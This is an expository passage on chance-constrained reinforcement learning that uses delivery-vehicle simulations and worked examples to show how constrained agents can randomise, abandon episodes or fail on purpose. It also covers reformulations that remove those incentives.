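With the flag as an input, the agent can earn 1.1. It takes the risky action first. If that goes well, it takes the careful action, since a second risk would exceed the allowance. If it fails, it takes the risky action again, because the episode already counts as a failure. This policy also fails in exactly 10% of episodes, and it doesn't need a coin flip to choose its actions.

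For a neural network, the flag is one extra input. A designer who dislikes reckless behaviour after a failure can withhold the flag. In the two-step example, this lowers the return by 0.074 and makes the agent equally cautious whether or not it has failed. Withholding the flag does not help inside the unsafe set, where the agent can tell from the state that it has failed, so the vehicle in the restricted area would still drive on.

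### Randomising between a safe plan and a risky one

At the robot's fork, the best policy under a 5% limit takes the short route in three episodes out of eight. Schmid and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy of this kind, which mixes at most two deterministic policies. The agent draws one of them before the episode and follows it to the end.

The proof represents each deterministic policy as a point whose coordinates are its safety probability and expected return. Choosing randomly between two policies can give any point on the line segment between them, so mixtures fill the convex hull of all the points. The best return for a given safety probability lies on the edge of this hull. Because the hull is two-dimensional, every point on its edge lies on a line segment between two of the original points.

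If the riskier policy is safe with probability $P_1$ and the safer one with probability $P_2$, the agent should draw the safer one with probability

$$\frac{(1-\delta)-P_1}{P_2-P_1}.$$

For the two routes, this is $(0.95-0.90)/(0.98-0.90) = 5/8$. To find the two policies, the program computes the best policy for one multiplier at a time. It repeatedly halves the interval between a multiplier that is too low and one that is too high, then mixes the policies from the two ends. Each halving halves the upper bound on the lost return.

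*Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for agents that can randomise in each state. In its model, the agent's risk over the next $T$ steps must stay within a limit from every safe state it reaches. Some optimal policy then chooses between two actions in each state by tossing a biased coin, and the actions and the bias depend on the state. If the permitted risk is zero, the coin is unnecessary, because both actions would have to be perfectly safe and the agent could always take the better one.

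A navigation example shows the gain from randomising. A point had to travel past dangerous regions to a goal, and at most 17% of trips could enter a dangerous region. The best deterministic policy found always went round the side and earned an average reward of 0.87. The randomised policy sometimes cut through the middle and otherwise took a wider detour than the deterministic one. It earned 1.83 at the same 17%. The advantage disappeared at a limit of about 22%, where a deterministic policy could also cut through the middle. The 17% is an average over the policy's random choices, so a trip through the middle has a higher risk than 17%.

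How well the agent can do depends on when it tosses the coin. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent can wait or go. Going leaves it where it is with probability 0.9, takes it to the goal with probability 0.09 and to disaster with probability 0.01. The agent has unlimited time, and its probability of disaster may be at most 9%. If it tosses the same coin at every step and has any chance of going, it will eventually reach either the goal or disaster, with a 10% probability of disaster. The only admissible policy of this kind therefore waits forever and never reaches the goal.

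An agent that tosses the coin once can go with probability 0.9 and otherwise wait forever. It meets the limit exactly and reaches the goal with probability 0.81. The gap between the two kinds of policy approaches 1 as the share of disasters among the outcomes shrinks. The example depends on unlimited time, however. If the episode ends after 100 steps, an agent that goes with probability 0.023 at each step also reaches the goal in about 81% of episodes, with a risk of about 9%.

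The first problem for policy gradients is that the usual Gaussian policy has a single peak, so it cannot randomize between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right without also sometimes choosing the middle. Shen and colleagues suggest a mixture of two Gaussians. They also describe a method that works with existing algorithms, which trains policies at several safety limits and then uses a linear program to find the best mixture of two. On the simulated robots of Safety Gym, this method raised the reward wherever the reward grew at an increasing rate as the limit loosened. Those tests limited the expected cost rather than the probability of failure.

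The published procedure for running the mixture draws a new policy at every time step, but the calculation behind it averages the results of whole policies, which requires drawing one policy per episode. In the two-step example, drawing once with probability 10/19 of taking two risky actions gives a safety probability of exactly 90%. Redrawing at the second step lowers it to 89.75%. The difference can be much larger if switching policies mid-episode is itself dangerous.

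### Failing on purpose

The failures so far came from risks the agent took for reward. Failure can also be attractive in itself if its cost is low. In a 2026 paper, Schmid and colleagues give an example with a single decision between two actions. One has a cost of 0 and always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The agent must minimize its expected cost while succeeding with a probability of at least 25%.

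If the agent takes the costly action with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p$ and its probability of success is $p/2$. The unique optimum is therefore $p = 0.5$. At this optimum, the agent skips the costly action and therefore fails in half of all episodes, and it takes the action but fails by chance in another quarter. Always taking the action would succeed in half of all episodes. Skipping it in some episodes doesn't reduce the cost of the successful ones, which is still 1 each.

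A primal-dual method tends toward the same solution. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on success, the costly action is worth $\lambda/2-1$ and the free action is worth 0. The agent therefore learns to always fail when $\lambda < 2$ and to never fail on purpose when $\lambda > 2$. The multiplier settles near 2 because only a mixture of the two actions gives a success rate of exactly 25%. Withholding the safety flag does not prevent this, because the result depends on neither the flag nor a long horizon.

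The incentive to use the allowed failures is strongest when the unsafe states also have the lowest cost. In the 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues moved the restricted area to the centre of the map, where the vehicle's cost is lowest. At a required safety of 60%, the optimal policy had a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for a method based on the union bound.

### Simulated deliveries at a 60% requirement

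The 2026 simulations show the same behaviour over longer episodes. An episode counted as safe if a vehicle on a square of 10 by 10 units reached a target within 15 steps without touching an obstacle, and at least 60% of episodes had to be safe. The cost was the sum of the vehicle's speeds, roughly the distance driven. The table gives average costs over 1,000 episodes for four layouts of obstacles. The standard policy minimises the expected cost of all episodes. The other two columns give results for the reformulation described below.

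| Layout | Standard, safe / unsafe | Reformulated, dynamic programming, safe / unsafe | Reformulated, reinforcement learning, safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 / 0.96 | 16.23 / 6.85 | 15.30 / 7.77 |
| Simple-Slit | 16.23 / 0.68 | 14.31 / 6.75 | 16.30 / 11.67 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 / 0.72 | 12.63 / 6.83 | 14.45 / 8.26 |
| Balls | 9.21 / 0.73 | 7.04 / 4.10 | 9.31 / 5.28 |

In the Simple-Slit layout, the standard policy's unsafe episodes had an average cost of 0.68, so the vehicle hardly left its starting point. The policy abandons some deliveries immediately and sends the rest by a long, safe route, at a cost of 16.23 each. There is a shorter route through a narrow slit between the obstacles, but the policy has little use for it because it has already used its allowed failures on the abandoned deliveries. Abandoning them lowers the cost more than taking the shortcut would.

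Schmid and colleagues also varied the safety requirement. With the standard policy, this changed only the number of abandoned deliveries, not the cost of a safe delivery. A customer who accepts a higher failure rate therefore does not get cheaper deliveries.

### Counting only selected successes

The fuel an aeroplane saves is irrelevant if it crashes. Correcting for this by setting the cost of every unsafe episode to zero and minimising what is left creates a new incentive to fail, because the agent can then erase an episode's high cost by crashing.

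Suppose that 70% of deliveries go smoothly and cost 10, while the other 30% meet a blocked road and cost 30 to finish safely. If the vehicle completes all of them, the expected cost is $0.7\times10+0.3\times30 = 16$. If it crashes whenever the road is blocked, 70% of deliveries are still safe, and the expected cost of the safe deliveries falls to 7. If only 60% must be safe, the vehicle can lower this cost to 6 by also crashing in one in seven of the smooth deliveries.

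Schmid and colleagues avoid this by letting the program choose which episodes count. Write $L$ for the total cost of an episode and $w$ for a weight between 0 and 1, which may depend on everything that happened in the episode. The problem is

$$\min_{\pi,\,w}\;\mathbb{E}[w\,L]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[w\,G]\ge1-\delta.$$

An episode with weight 0 adds nothing to the cost, but it does not count towards the safety requirement either. The program therefore minimises the cost of the lowest-cost safe episodes that together have a probability of 60%. In the example, it counts six out of seven smooth deliveries, at an expected cost of 6. The deliveries on the blocked road have weight 0 whether they end safely or not, so crashing them no longer lowers the cost.

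For a fixed multiplier, an episode contributes $w(L-\lambda G)$. The best weight is 1 if the episode is safe and costs less than $\lambda$, and 0 otherwise. (One formula in the paper puts the threshold at $\lambda\delta$, because it also multiplies a constant term by the weight, but the problem that the program actually solves has the threshold at $\lambda$.) With this weight, the agent maximises

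$$\mathbb{E}\big[G\,(\lambda-L)^+\big].$$

The payoff at the end of the episode is $\lambda-L$ if the episode is safe and its cost $L$ is below $\lambda$, and zero otherwise. The score method applies directly, with $G(\lambda-L)^+$ as the weight on the scores. To restore the Markov property, the designer adds the cost incurred so far to the state, along with the safety flag if the agent can leave the unsafe set after entering it.

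In the Simple-Slit layout, the reformulation lowered the average cost of a safe delivery from 16.23 to 14.31, because the vehicle now used its allowed failures to attempt the slit. The average cost over all episodes rose from 9.46 to 11.39, since the vehicle no longer saved energy by staying put. In a similar layout with a slit, the multiplier controlled the trade-off between success and cost as intended. At $\lambda = 14$ the vehicle took the slit and succeeded in 46% of episodes at a cost of 12.41. At $\lambda = 20$ it drove round the obstacles and succeeded in 96%, at a cost of 16.99.

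The reformulation removes the incentive to fail on purpose, but does not always forbid it. In the one-decision example, the agent can take the costly action every time and count half of its successes, or take it half the time and count them all. Both give an expected cost of 0.25, so both are optimal. Schmid and colleagues add a second optimisation that selects the safest of the optimal policies, which succeeds in 50% of episodes. They found no such ties in their longer simulations.

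### Other remedies

Ending the episode at the first failure prevents reckless behaviour afterwards. It also discourages deliberate failure when the agent collects positive rewards, as in the grid world of Geibel and Wysotzki. But when the rewards are negative, it encourages failure, because failing spares the agent the remaining penalties. A delivery vehicle penalised for every metre it drives would avoid the penalties for the rest of the trip by crashing into the first obstacle. In the one-decision example, ending the episode changes nothing.

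A fixed penalty for each failed episode works if it is large enough. With a penalty of $\kappa$ in the one-decision example, the free action has an expected cost of $\kappa$ and the costly one $1+\kappa/2$. If $\kappa$ is above 2, the agent always takes the costly action and succeeds half the time. If $\kappa$ is below 2, the agent still fails on purpose in half of its episodes, as it does without the penalty. The designer therefore has to know how much cost a failure saves. The penalty also has no effect on behaviour after a failure.

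A penalty for every unsafe step does restrain the agent after a failure, but it penalizes late failures less than early ones. Suppose that a failure is permanent and an episode has three steps. A policy with a 10% risk of failing at the first step incurs an average penalty of $0.3\lambda$, while one with a 20% risk at the last step incurs only $0.2\lambda$. If the policies are otherwise equal, the second has the higher penalized return for every $\lambda$, although it fails twice as often. In the fishery, the policy with this penalty protected the stock until shortly before the end of the episode and then fished it to collapse.

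The reformulation needs no penalty to tune beyond the multiplier, and it suits tasks in which the severity of a failure does not matter, because it treats all failures alike. The standard policy's failed deliveries were mostly vehicles that stayed at home, while the reformulated policy's failures are what Schmid and colleagues call "collateral damage" of risky manoeuvres close to the obstacles. For a real delivery service, a parcel that never leaves the depot is better than a collision. A designer who agrees should set separate limits for late deliveries and for collisions, because a single indicator cannot distinguish them, whatever weights are chosen.

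### Where using the allowance is legitimate

Exploiting the allowance is sometimes what the designer wants. Schmid and colleagues give the example of an office that should stay at 23 °C in summer. Reaching 26 °C on some afternoons harms nobody, and the building can return to its normal temperature. A designer who permits this on 5% of days presumably wants the controller to choose the days when cooling is most expensive, and an optimal policy under the standard formulation does so.

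Even here, once the office has exceeded its limit for a minute, the constraint gives the controller no reason to cool it again that day. A limit on the total time above 23 °C, or a budget of degree-hours, describes the requirement better. Schmid and colleagues (2023) conclude that the joint chance constraint suits tasks that start afresh after each episode, repeat very often and have constraints that no longer matter once broken.

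### Reinforcement learning against dynamic programming

Dynamic programming needs a model of the dynamics and a grid over the states. The grid in the delivery simulations covered two position coordinates and the accumulated cost. It had 562,500 cells, and solving the problem for each value of the multiplier took 80 to 110 seconds. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this method is infeasible for a robot with many joints. Schmid and colleagues therefore also solved the reformulated problem with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that encourages exploration by rewarding randomness in the policy.

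Training was difficult because the reward is sparse. The agent receives it only at the last step, and only if it has reached the target. Training had three stages. The agent first learned to reach the target from random starting points, with a large multiplier, and then practised from the true starting point. In the last stage, the program lowered the multiplier until about 60% of episodes were safe, running 1,000 simulated episodes to measure safety before each change.

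Training took between 91 and 132 minutes. In the Simple layout, reinforcement learning did better than dynamic programming, and its safe deliveries had a cost of 15.30 instead of 16.23. This is possible because dynamic programming was optimal only for the grid and the 50 actions it could choose from. In the other three layouts, reinforcement learning did worse, and its safe deliveries had a slightly higher cost than even the standard policy's. In Simple-Slit, it never learned to use the slit. Schmid and colleagues suspect that starting from a very safe policy left the agent at a local optimum with cautious routes.

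Part of the difference may come from unequal safety. The average costs imply that the reinforcement learning policies succeeded in about 63% to 66% of episodes, and the dynamic programming policies in about 57% to 62%. In Simple-Slit the gap is about two percentage points, too small to explain a difference of 2 in the cost of a safe delivery. The agent's failures there cost 11.67 on average, so it no longer gave up at the start, but it gained nothing from the risks it was allowed to take.
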